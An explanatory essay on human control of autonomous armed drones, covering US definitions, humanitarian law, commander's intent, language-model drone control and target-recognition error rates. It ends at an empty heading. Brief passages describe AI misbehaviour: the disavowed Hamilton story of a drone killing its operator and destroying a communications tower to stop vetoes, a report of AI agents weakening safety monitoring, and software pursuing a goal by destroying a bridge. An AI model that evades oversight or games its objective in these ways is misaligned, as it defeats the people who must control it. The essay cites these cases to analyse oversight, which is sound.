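# Human Oversight of Autonomous Drones: Context, Intent and Control over the Use of Force

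## Drones, autonomy and the human's part in a strike

A drone is an aircraft with no crew on board. Armed forces long used drones mainly for surveillance, and later armed some of them with missiles. In the war in Ukraine, drones have become the main means of attack. They carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Most of these drones still depend on a person operating them by radio, but a growing number also carry software that does part of the operator's work.

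Governments and non-governmental organisations disagree about how much of a strike to hand over to machines. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, counts some 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations that want a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. The US government does not support a ban, and argued in a 2018 white paper that automated targeting can hit military targets more accurately and with less danger to civilians. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions" and that "AI is not making lethal decisions", CNN reported.

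### The steps of a strike

Soldiers call the sequence that leads to a strike the kill chain. Armed forces divide it in different ways, but six steps cover it. Suppose a commander wants to cut off an enemy gun battery's supply of shells before a dawn attack and has one drone to send over the supply road. Someone or something has to find a vehicle on that road, identify it as a military truck, select it as the target, approve the attack, guide the drone into it, and then assess the result.

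A target recogniser is software that finds and identifies objects in sensor data, giving each a label and a score. A score of 0.91 for "truck" means the image fits the label well, but it does not indicate who owns the truck or what is under the canvas. CSIS describes automatic target recognition as routine in Ukraine, along with software that helps with navigation.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, gives the fullest official list of what software may do. An operator can keep the choice of target while the weapon's software acquires, tracks and identifies possible targets, points them out to the operator, ranks the ones the operator has selected, times the shot, and steers the last part of the flight (terminal guidance). The list does not include assessing the strike's results. Software can compare pictures of the road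 taken before and after the strike, but the pictures cannot show whether the battery has run short of shells.

People still do much of the work in a drone strike by hand. For one strike with a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its onboard camera, CSIS counts three to six people: the pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. An army that flies hundreds of thousands of drones a month has reason to want fewer people involved in each strike.

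Software can also shape a strike before any drone takes off. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that the United States had hit more than 2,000 targets about a week into its strikes on Iran in early 2026, and that its forces were using AI tools to manage the data behind the campaign. A person who approves a target may be approving the first item on a list that software produced. CNN noted that the law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the kill chain they may use AI. CSIS would therefore define autonomous weapons to include the software that assigns the targets as well as the aircraft that flies to them.

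### What kinds of drone there are

A person flies a remotely piloted drone over a radio link and fires its weapons, and the aircraft normally returns. A loitering munition waits over an area and destroys itself when it hits a target. The term "loitering munition" describes how the weapon reaches its target but does not specify who or what selects that target, which is why both sides of the argument about autonomy cite these weapons.

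Any type of drone can have terminal guidance. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could chase a target that a person had already chosen, even after losing the radio link. Human operators still did most of the flying and gave up control only at the final dive, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 analysis on the legal website Just Security.

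Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks particular targets without further human action. It is unclear whether Russia's V2U drone already works this way in Ukraine. CSIS writes in one place that nobody has fielded full autonomy on board a drone, and in another that Russia is doing so.

### One truck, three ways

Suppose the drone over the supply road carries a camera, a target recogniser and terminal guidance, and a green truck comes round the bend. The same drone can fly the mission in three ways.

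With a human in the loop, the software draws a box round the truck and waits. The operator looks at the image, perhaps asks headquarters whether any friendly vehicles are on that road, then approves or declines the strike. The drone steers itself to the truck only after approval. If the operator is distracted or unsure, or has lost the image, the drone does not strike.

With a human on the loop, the software selects the truck and begins the attack, and the operator gets an alert and a button to stop it. If the dive takes eight seconds, the operator has that long to notice the alert, understand the scene and decide. The operator, screen and aircraft may be exactly the same as before, but now the truck is destroyed if the operator is distracted and does nothing.

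With a human out of the loop, the operator does everything before launch. They mark a stretch of road, set a limit of two hours, enter "military truck" as the target type, and launch the drone. It attacks the first object that scores high enough as a match. People have made quite detailed decisions about what kind of object to attack, where and when, but no one has decided to attack that particular object.

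Even with an operator "in the loop", often nobody can call the weapon back after launch. An operator may select a truck, launch a fire-and-forget weapon at it and have no means of stopping the weapon when the truck pulls up beside a bus. That operator was in the loop only for target selection. An operator "on the loop" has no say in the selection but has a chance, however short, to stop the attack.

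### The US definitions, and a drone from the 1990s

The Congressional Research Service matches "in the loop" to the US directive's semi-autonomous category, "on the loop" to operator-supervised, and "out of the loop" to fully autonomous. Officials use the directive's wording to decide which weapons need special approval.

The Department of Defense defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups "that have been selected by an operator". An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This category includes operator-supervised weapons, which give a person "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements". US policy therefore classes a drone with a human on the loop as an autonomous weapon, even though someone is watching it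 the whole time.

The 2012 version of the directive used the phrase "by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists recorded at the time. The 2023 version dropped the word "human", but this makes little difference because its glossary defines an operator as a person.

The phrase "specific target groups" matters more, because under the definition an operator who selects a group has selected every vehicle in it. A loose reading of "group" would therefore let almost any weapon pass as semi-autonomous. The Department of Defense tries to prevent this by counting a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a model of tank. By that test, an operator has selected a specific group if the target is "the three trucks now parked at the crossroads", but not if it is "any military truck on this road before midnight".

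Just Security describes a harder case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The definition does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that seem to belong to the original formation. If they do, it becomes hard to argue that the operator selected what they hit.

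The phrase "is intended to" makes the category depend on both what a weapon can do and how an army means to use it. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. Yet its chief executive said in 2023, as Just Security recounts, that a person makes the final call on each target. A change of settings and orders could move the same aircraft from one category to another, and outsiders would find that change hard to see. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya with no data link to an operator. Some analysts interpreted this as a fully autonomous attack, which the manufacturer disputes.

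US policy, set out in a Pentagon directive, allows autonomous weapons but subjects most of them to review by senior officials. It also requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is one of several competing standards for human control. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the president ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that.

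Weapons of this kind are older than any of these texts. From the early 1990s the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters, and Just Security judges that it was arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. The people who launched it chose the area and the type of target, but no one chose the individual radar. The electronics of that period were good enough for this because an active air-defence radar gives off a signal that few civilian objects share. The Harpy only had to match the signal and fly towards its source.

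A sensor that picks up radio waves can detect a radar, but a truck gives off no such signal. The sensor also cannot detect a family sheltering next to the radar's antenna, and the attacker must legally take that family into account.

### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, binds all attackers, whatever weapon they use. Three of its rules apply to every drone strike. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out these rules, and states that have not ratified it, including the United States, accept the core of all three.

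Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. The commander may attack the truck on the supply road if it is carrying shells to the battery, but not if it is a baker's truck of the same model carrying flour for the town.

Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose the ammunition truck stops for fuel next to a queue of thirty people outside a clinic. The commander has to weigh the likely deaths in that queue against the military advantage of destroying the shells, and the law gives no formula for comparing the two. The advantage also depends on the plan. It is greater if the shells would otherwise be fired at the dawn attack than if that attack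 has been called off.

Precautions are the steps that an attacker must take, as far as feasible, to comply with the other two rules and limit civilian harm. They include checking the target, choosing a weapon and a moment that will hurt fewer people, and cancelling an attack when it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. For the truck, this could mean following it for another two kilometres until it has left the village.

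### The argument for human direction

The commander needs to know what the truck carries, where it is going, why people have gathered round it and what stopping it tonight would achieve. The truck's outline reveals very little of this. These facts concern both the people on the ground and the commander's own plan. A lawful strike can also be a blunder. If the commander had wanted to follow the truck to find the hidden battery, a drone that destroyed it on the road would have ruined the operation without breaking any rule.

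Many governments, soldiers and scholars conclude from considerations like these that a human must stay in charge. Their conclusion joins two demands, that a human direct the use of force and that a human approve it, and the two can come apart: the operator who set the road, the hours and the target type before launch directed a strike without approving the attack on any particular truck. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

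1. Whether a strike is lawful and useful depends on the commander's purpose and on what the people below are doing and intend to do.
2. The drone's software cannot grasp either of these.
3. A human can grasp them, and can act on that understanding in time.
4. Therefore a human must direct and approve the use of force.

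## Direction: turning a commander's purpose into instructions for a drone

Armies call the purpose behind an order the commander's intent. The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), a manual on command and control, defines it as "a clear and concise expression of the purpose of the operation" and of the situation the commander wants at the end. Commanders usually put it in one short paragraph. They can add key tasks, such as holding a piece of ground, that the force as a whole must complete to bring about that situation.

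Soldiers receive a purpose as well as a task because the task may stop making sense. A platoon ordered only to destroy trucks on an enemy gun battery's supply road will keep watching the road after the enemy has switched to boats. If the platoon also knows that the purpose is to leave the battery without shells at dawn, it can move to the river without waiting for new orders.

In mission command, the commander sets out the result and the limits, and subordinates decide how to get there. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, promoted an early form of it because he thought no plan held with any certainty beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force. Under Prussian doctrine, officers were expected to adapt to what they saw, even when that meant going against earlier instructions. According to Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) in *Meaningful Human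 Command*, many Western armies now profess mission command and NATO has adopted it for the whole alliance, though armies differ a good deal in how they practise it.

The American manual illustrates the idea with an exchange from the Civil War. In April 1864 General Ulysses Grant asked William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources as much as he could, but left the plan to him. Six days later Sherman wrote back with a plan and what he understood its purpose to be, which included keeping Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant. Grant could tell from the reply whether Sherman had understood him. The U.S. Army similarly advises commanders to deliver their intent in person, so that listeners can ask what they mean.

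### What the drone receives instead

A drone receives its instructions as a list of settings, which Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, calls the "program" in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). The list covers the classes of target the drone may attack, the rules it applies and how much it may do without a person. Carey would add a map that sets different limits for different areas and hours. Software can check each of these entries against a sensor, a clock or a navigation system.

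According to Hvylya's *Petraeus Reveals the Real Autonomous Warfare Problem Hiding Behind the Drone Hype*, the retired American general David Petraeus and a co-author want commanders to specify boundaries, time limits, target criteria, conditions for breaking off, and what the drone should do in situations nobody anticipated. The last of these is the hardest to write. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) still argues that commanders should build their intent into the algorithm beforehand, because stopping to ask a human slows the software down and leaves the human with only a few options.

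In a 2025 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, US Army intelligence officer Matthew Corbett describes what "commander's intent for machines" might look like. He complains that today's autonomous drones follow a rigid mission plan and cannot change their tasks without explicit human input. In his fictional example, jamming cuts the link between some reconnaissance drones and their operators. Each drone then switches to tasks loaded before launch. It flies to a series of search areas in order, scans for objects on a ranked target list and works out the coordinates of any matches. It then flies back towards its operator until the link returns and it can send the coordinates.

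Corbett chose key tasks because they are the easiest part of commander's intent to turn into machine inputs. But the Army tells commanders to attach a purpose to each key task, so that subordinates can judge when to depart from it. Corbett's drone has no input that would let it make this judgment, so if the enemy had moved everything to the next valley, it would still search the empty areas in the order it was given.

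### A bridge until 18:00

Suppose a commander's troops are fighting for a town on the west bank of a river while enemy reserves wait on the east bank. The commander's purpose is to keep vehicles from bringing reinforcements across the bridge until 18:00. A staff officer turns this into an instruction that a loitering munition can carry out without a radio link: attack trucks near the bridge until 18:00. At 14:00 a column of army trucks full of soldiers approaches from the east. Striking it would follow the instruction and serve the purpose.

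At 15:00 an army ambulance built on a truck chassis comes to collect the wounded. The target recogniser gives "truck" a high score and the drone attacks. The strike is unlawful because the law protects ambulances. It also does nothing to keep reinforcements out, because the ambulance carried none. The drone is now used up, so the next column of soldiers crosses unopposed. The staff officer could have excluded vehicles marked with a red cross or red crescent, but that rule would fail to protect an ambulance with mud over its emblem or a farm lorry with wounded people under the tarpaulin.

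Suppose the drone is still in the air at 16:00, when the unit begins to retreat and twenty trucks leave the town and cross the bridge eastwards. Soldiers who retreat without surrendering generally remain lawful targets, so the law may not rule out a strike. But the commander wanted fewer enemy soldiers in the town, and the retreat achieves that. A burning truck on the bridge would trap the rest of the unit on the west bank, where they would have to fight on. A rule that allowed attacks only on westbound trucks would prevent this, but it could fail if trucks turned round. Another commander, who expected to face the same unit the next day, might want it destroyed and could have given the drone the same instruction.

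A ceasefire begins at 17:00, but the drone's time limit runs to 18:00. At 17:20 the drone attacks a truck carrying food across to the town. The strike could restart the war. The operator could have called the drone off, but jamming has cut the link. A soldier with a broken radio would not have heard about the ceasefire either, so this case is weaker evidence against machines than the ambulance or the retreat. Still, the soldier might notice that the guns had gone quiet and people were walking in the open, and hold fire until someone explained.

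The instruction is also too narrow. Reinforcements could cross in buses, or in armoured carriers that the recogniser does not label as trucks, and the drone would circle overhead while they passed.

### Why nobody can write the full list

Each fix to the instruction in the bridge example added a rule that covered only the cases its author had thought of. Let S be the set of situations in which a strike would serve the commander's purpose, and R the set in which the instruction triggers one. The ambulance case is in R but not S, so the drone attacks when it should not, while the case of the buses is in S but not R, so the drone fails to attack when it should. To write a complete instruction, the staff officer has to make R and S match before launch.

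If twenty yes-or-no facts could affect the decision, they would combine in 2^20 ways, or slightly more than a million. A good rule covers many combinations at once, so the officer does not need a million rules. But the officer does have to know in advance which twenty facts will matter, and it may not occur to anyone that morning to include a ceasefire.

A soldier who knows the commander's purpose can judge whether a strike would help achieve it. Software given that purpose as a goal might achieve it in a way the commander doesn't want. For instance, if the goal is that as few enemy vehicles as possible cross the bridge before 18:00, destroying the bridge would achieve it perfectly. But the commander may want to drive across the bridge at 19:00, and not have said so because any officer would have assumed it.

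A well-known story about an American drone illustrates a similar point, though its events never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulation to a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In his account, a drone earned points for destroying air-defence missile sites, but a human operator could forbid each attack. The drone killed the operator because the refusals were costing it points. When its trainers deducted points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

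Hamilton later told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*. He added that the Air Force had never tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated". Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, denied that the service had run any such simulation.

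The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone behaves, but it is a fair illustration. The points rewarded destroying missile sites, while the Air Force would have wanted to destroy only the sites its operator had approved. The War Zone asked why anyone would only deduct points for attacking friendly forces when software could block such attacks. A block would be safer because no number of points could outweigh it, but one that protected only the operator would leave the tower exposed. The drone at the bridge earns no points and makes no plans, yet it still defeats its commander's purpose by matching pictures to a label.

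### Weights set by the commander

David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, proposes putting numbers on the trade-offs. In 2014 he chaired a commission which concluded that nobody could program lethal autonomous weapons to fight on land in line with the Geneva Conventions. He explained why he had changed his mind in a June 2026 talk, adapted as *Drone warfare with a moral code* in Engelsberg Ideas.

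Omand begins with the questions that a person approving a strike must answer today. Is the target legitimate, and how reliable is the intelligence identifying it? What would the strike achieve, how many civilians would it probably hurt, and is that harm proportionate? Could another method do less harm, and can the decision wait? He regards these as weighted trade-offs. Human commanders would set the weights, the software would look for the best option under them, and a log would record the result. If a strike went wrong, the commander who set the weights would be accountable.

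Omand gives no formula, but a simple one shows what weights can do. Let M be the military value of destroying a target, p the probability that the software has identified it correctly, C the expected number of civilian casualties, and w the weight the commander puts on each casualty. The software attacks only if

p × M − w × C > 0

For a truck full of reinforcements, take M = 10, p = 0.9 and C = 0.5. If the commander sets w at 4, the result is 9 − 2 = 7 and the drone attacks. If the commander sets w at 20, it is 9 − 10 = −1 and the drone holds off. An investigator could later read the weight and ask the commander to defend it. Omand contrasts this with a decision a person makes in three seconds under fire, which is very hard to reconstruct.

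For the retreating trucks, the values of p, C and w can all stay the same, but M drops to zero or below, because destroying a truck that is leaving the town does not keep anyone out of it. The weights set how much civilian harm counts, but not what a strike is worth, so the software can get M right only by working out how the strike would contribute to the commander's plan, which was the original difficulty.

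Carey cites Omand's proposal with approval but raises a further problem with settings chosen in advance. A single flight may pass over an inhabited village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy ground, and the same settings may not suit all three. Changing the settings in flight requires a radio link, and armies want autonomous drones largely because they cannot count on having one.

### Orders in plain language

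The US Army would like drones to work directly from a commander's purpose. Brigadier General Travis McIntosh, deputy commander of the 101st Airborne Division, told a conference in October 2025 that launching a drone ambush took four soldiers, which he called "the wrong math". He wanted to fly drones "by command, not by pilot", and said autonomy would become useful "when your drones can understand commander's intent" (Defense One, *The Army wants drones that understand ‘commander’s intent’*, 2025).

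Major General Clair Gill, the Army's top aviator, described a more modest ability on the same panel. Gill said soldiers could already use large language models, AI systems trained on text, to tell a drone what to do, and its algorithms would then execute the order "in a very disciplined fashion". McIntosh's threshold goes beyond this faithful execution, because it requires a drone to respond as a good lieutenant would when the task no longer fits the situation.

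In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million prize for software that can turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into action by machines, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). Troops would give orders in "plain language that expresses desired effects", Defense One reported in *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026). In November the Pentagon said it had advanced the programme, which is meant to let one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

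Civilian researchers have a similar aim. In search and rescue, an operator normally has to translate an intention into a long series of machine commands by hand. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) describes this as slow and prone to error under pressure, and uses a language model to do it instead.

How well this works depends heavily on the model and the mission. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) gave six language models missions in ordinary language and let each direct ten simulated drones, with ten runs per mission. In one mission, the drones had to collect readings from four ground sensors, and the model had to switch on irrigation if the readings showed low humidity or high temperature. The best model, GLM 4.7, completed the mission in 90 percent of runs. GPT-5.2 collected all the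 readings in 90 percent of runs, but it made the right decision and completed the mission in only 40 percent, mostly because it turned the water on when it should not have. The decision required checking two numerical thresholds, which is far simpler than deciding whether a convoy is still worth attacking.

In another mission, the drones had to spread out to cover an area and then land. With a planning tool, GPT-5.2 often sent them to the right places but failed to land and disarm them all, although its standing instructions required it to finish safely. Only 20 percent of its runs counted as successes. AI companies have released much stronger models since these tests, so the scores probably understate what large models can now do.

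Some designers make orders safer by limiting what an order can mean. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) checks each plan from a language model against a list of permitted actions. In *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026) use a small model to match spoken orders to one of 13 commands, such as inspect, survey or abort. They call the chosen command the operator's "intent", a much narrower concept than commander's intent. In tests with synthetic speech in 11 accents, the system identified both the command and the drone correctly 70 percent of the time in clean audio and 63 percent in noise.

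Many of the errors came from mishearing, but some came from misinterpreting what the operator meant. "Abort" ended the mission and made the drone return or land, whereas "suspend" left it hovering. When an operator used a phrase such as "stop what you are doing", the model could choose the wrong command. That mistake could leave an armed drone hovering over the bridge at 17:00, during a ceasefire.

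In *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026), the arms manufacturer BAE Systems proposes letting software plan more freely but checking its plans. An operator states the mission's intent, AI works out how to achieve it, and a fixed layer of rules tests every action against the rules of engagement, human authorisations and geographical limits. This layer could stop a strike outside the permitted area, but it would stop a strike on the retreating convoy only if someone had written a rule about retreats or required a person to approve the strike.

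### What fits on a small drone

The largest models run in data centres. *Cloud, Edge, or Split?* (2026) describes three ways for a drone to use a model that handles both images and language: running it on a remote server, running it on board, or dividing the work between the two. Running even a light model on board can strain a drone's processor and memory and shorten its flight. *PAWN* (2026) used a server and tested a real drone on 200 outdoor navigation tasks, connecting it to the model over a mobile phone network. On a battlefield, jamming would cut that connection, leaving the drone without the model when it had to act alone.

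Larger models can be too slow to run on board. In *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models* (2026), an uncompressed model with 11 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) ran too slowly on limited hardware to keep a drone inside its safety zone. *LiteVLA-H* (Williams, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built for onboard use with 256 million parameters. The smallest model in the test by Iannoli and colleagues had about thirty times as many, and it never completed the irrigation mission.

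*A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that fits on a small drone's own computer, partly because it discards three-quarters of the image data during processing. The system reached a success rate of 92.7 percent in navigation tests, and the drone could follow instructions such as moving to the right of an object or flying through a ring. These tasks have a visible end point, unlike an instruction such as "Keep the town from being reinforced", which may require the drone to take no action for hours.

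The second premise of the argument for human direction therefore holds for drones now in use with respect to the commander's purpose. Their software works from labels, areas and times, and cannot detect when these no longer serve that purpose.

The premise is too strong if applied to all software. A current large model given the whole written order and a report that the trucks are leaving town can work out that attacking them would not help. But such a model is not dependable, and greater ability has not made it so. ABC News reported in October 2026 that AI agents at OpenAI had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Hepworth and colleagues also reach a mixed view, answering "Yes and No" on whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command.

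Soldiers misread their commanders too, and armies spend years training them to do it less. Large models might help prevent misreadings before launch, when model size and jamming matter less. A model at headquarters could write out its interpretation of the order, as Sherman did for Grant, and list cases for the commander to decide, such as the ambulance and the retreat. The drone would still have to recognise those cases when they arose. From the air, a retreating column can look like one moving round to attack from another side, and the difference lies in what the people in the trucks intend.

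## Context: judging what the people a drone sees mean to do

An observer can tell a retreat from a flanking move only by inferring the drivers' intent from how they drive. The law does not always require this inference, because an attacker may strike enemy soldiers for who they are, whatever they are doing. But conduct and intent matter legally when the attacker does not know who people are, when civilians join the fighting, and when soldiers have stopped fighting.

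### Five judgements a strike can turn on

Soldiers have to judge hostile intent when they meet people whose side they do not know. Rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may fire, generally let them defend themselves against someone who is about to attack. A camera can show a man digging beside a road at night, but not whether he is burying a bomb or clearing a drain. An hour of earlier footage might show which it is, or someone who knows when local farmers open their ditches might be able to tell.

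Surrender is easier to see because an enemy has to show it clearly. Additional Protocol I protects an enemy who does so, commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. A camera can pick up raised hands or a dropped rifle. But the treaty specifies no signal for surrendering to an aircraft, a soldier may raise an arm only to shield his face, and some fighters fake surrender, which the law forbids. The weapon must also be designed to detect surrender. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) recounts an attack near Bakhmut in 2024 in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. Their Ukrainian maker said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", which makes no allowance for surrender.

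The law also protects soldiers whose wounds have left them unable to defend themselves. An attacker who sees a man lying still needs to know whether he is unconscious, asleep, hiding or taking aim. A thermal camera shows that his body is warm, which would be true in all four cases. Medics may wear an emblem, but most protected people do not, so an autonomous weapon would have to recognise them from their condition, as *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out. Looking for weapons would not solve this, because an enemy soldier without a rifle is still a lawful target, and a badly wounded soldier may be lying on his rifle.

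Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross set three tests for this in its 2009 guidance: the act must be likely to cause enough harm, it must cause that harm directly, and it must be designed to support one side against the other, whatever the person privately intends. Under this guidance, a civilian who drives shells to a gun that is firing takes a direct part, while one who drives the same shells from a factory to a distant port does not. The shells are a lawful target on both journeys, but the driver's legal status depends on where the shells are going.

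Proportionality requires weighing the expected civilian harm of a strike against its military advantage. A drone can count people standing outside a clinic but not the patients inside, and its images don't show how much military advantage destroying the target would bring. US forces have simplified the weighing with a non-combatant casualty value, which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses as a threshold of acceptable civilian harm when testing language models. Software can easily check whether an estimate of three deaths is below a limit of five, but a strike below the limit can still be excessive if the target has little military value, such as one old truck.

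### From image to label to score

A camera delivers each frame as a grid of numbers that record brightness and colour. To build a target recogniser, engineers collect many thousands of frames, have people draw boxes round the objects and label them, and train a neural network until its boxes and labels match theirs. When the network receives a new frame, its early layers respond to edges and textures, and its later layers combine these into larger patterns such as wheels or a cab. The network outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a score. The software then discards every box with a score below a threshold that a person has chosen.

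Someone needs to check the network's scores on similar images before a score of 0.91 can be taken to mean that 91 out of 100 such objects are trucks. The network can also only assign labels from its list, so if the list contains "truck" and "tank" but not "mobile library", it may label a mobile library a truck.

Drone footage often shows too little detail to judge what people mean to do. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MM-UAVBench*, assembled questions about real drone footage and found that the people they had marked each filled 0.2 percent of the frame on average. At the footage's average resolution, that is a patch of roughly 58 by 58 pixels. A rifle or a broom would be a line a few pixels thick, so the two could be hard to tell apart.

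Image recognisers do worse in surroundings unlike those in their training images. A network that learned trucks from photographs of clean vehicles in summer may miss one covered in snow, or mistake a burnt-out barn for a truck. In peacetime, engineers can collect more pictures. In *Bounded Autonomy*, a chapter on military AI, Schraagen doubts that this works in war. The chapter quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay's remark that AI is "an economic product of peace", because it needs plentiful data and stable judgements, which war destroys.

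The enemy also tries to cause mistakes. Target-recognition software gives an inflatable tank a high score because it looks like a tank, while netting and mud lower the score of a real one. An attacker who strikes a decoy usually loses no more than a drone. Camouflage can do more harm by putting civilians at risk, because an army that hides shells in bakers' vans gives its opponent a reason to add "van" to the target list.

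Even a correct label doesn't settle whether someone is a lawful target, since a "person with rifle" may be a fighter, a policeman or a shepherd. Some civilian security systems detect objects and assess behaviour separately. In *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026), one model searches the video for guns, knives and blunt objects, and a second model assesses what the person is doing only if the first finds one. This saves computing, but the second model never assesses anyone whose weapon the first model misses.

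In July 2026, operators programmed a Russian drone to destroy propane tanks at a filling station in Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia region. It flew with no link to a person and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building, exploded near sheltering civilians and killed three of them, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who writes that the operators had selected "a target category, not a victim". The immediate fault seems to have been in the steering, so better recognition software might not have prevented the deaths. But an instruction to find propane tanks contains no information about the people sheltering near them.

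### Why rare targets produce false alarms

Suppose 1,000 vehicles use the supply road in a day and 10 of them are military. The recogniser detects 95 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. On average, it flags 9.5 of the 10 military vehicles and 9.9 of the 990 civilian ones, so 51 percent of its 19.4 alarms are false. Although the recogniser classifies about 99 percent of all the vehicles correctly, a drone that attacked on every alarm would hit civilian vehicles slightly more often than military ones.

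The result depends heavily on the traffic. Let b be the share of vehicles that are military, s the share of these that the recogniser catches, and f the share of civilian vehicles it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are correct is then

s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

On a road near the front that most civilians have left, half the vehicles might be military. The same recogniser would produce 475 correct alarms and 5 false ones there. An army that tests a drone on a range full of tanks will therefore learn little about how the drone would perform in a town.

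Engineers can cut false alarms by raising the threshold, but the system will then miss more real targets. Even if they cut f to a tenth of its value without losing any real targets, about one alarm in eleven would still be false. Under Additional Protocol I, attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but the treaty sets no percentage, so someone has to choose one. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* is written partly for the officials who set weapons' performance parameters and thereby decide how many civilian trucks an army will accept hitting.

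A second check can remove most false alarms if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose another recogniser with the same error rates examines the 19.4 flagged vehicles. It would confirm about 9 of the military ones and 0.1 of the civilian ones, so only 1 percent of the confirmed alarms would be false. But if the baker drives an old army truck, both recognisers will probably misidentify it, and so will a person looking at the same picture. A telephone call to someone who knows the baker is a better check because it doesn't depend on what the truck looks like.

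### "AI computes; it does not judge"

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. In August 2009 they were twenty hours into a firefight in the Khowst mountains, with several casualties and smoke drifting up the ridge. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-powered scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers.

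Ramos argues from this that humans should stay in charge of lethal decisions. The essay accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where little can confuse them, but close combat on the ground is harder to interpret. A child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a figure at a window may be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. Soldiers infer intent from such scenes, whereas software compares pixels with patterns it has learned. "AI computes; it does not judge", Ramos writes, arguing that more data and computing power will not change that.

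The incident is awkward evidence for this conclusion because the judgement that failed was human. Ramos misjudged the situation despite having air support, radios and elite troops. A critic could reasonably reply that if human judgement fails even under good conditions, armies should look for something better.

It does not show that a machine would have done better, though. Software given the same intercepts and reports would probably have recommended firing too, because they all agreed. Soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is closing in are more likely to see an enemy in a moving shape, so the inputs may have agreed partly because they were not independent. Several reports that share the same mistake provide about as much evidence as one.

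Ramos did not know where the other Rangers were. Software can track positions without understanding anyone's intentions, and Ramos concedes that a system that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. The incident therefore supports giving a commander a machine that warns of such contradictions. It provides little evidence about whether the machine could replace the commander, because the mistake did not depend on interpreting a stranger's behaviour.

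The argument does not show that how software works limits what it can achieve. We cannot work out how often software will be wrong from a description of pixels and patterns, any more than we could work out how often a sniper will be wrong from a description of nerve cells. If "judging" means reaching the right answer about the child by the road, the claim needs evidence about answers. If it means something more, such as understanding what a death is, the argument is a moral one that accuracy scores cannot settle. Ramos's point about deception is stronger because it gives a reason to expect failures. Enemies change their behaviour, so patterns from last month's fighting may not hold today.

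### Arkin's case for the machine

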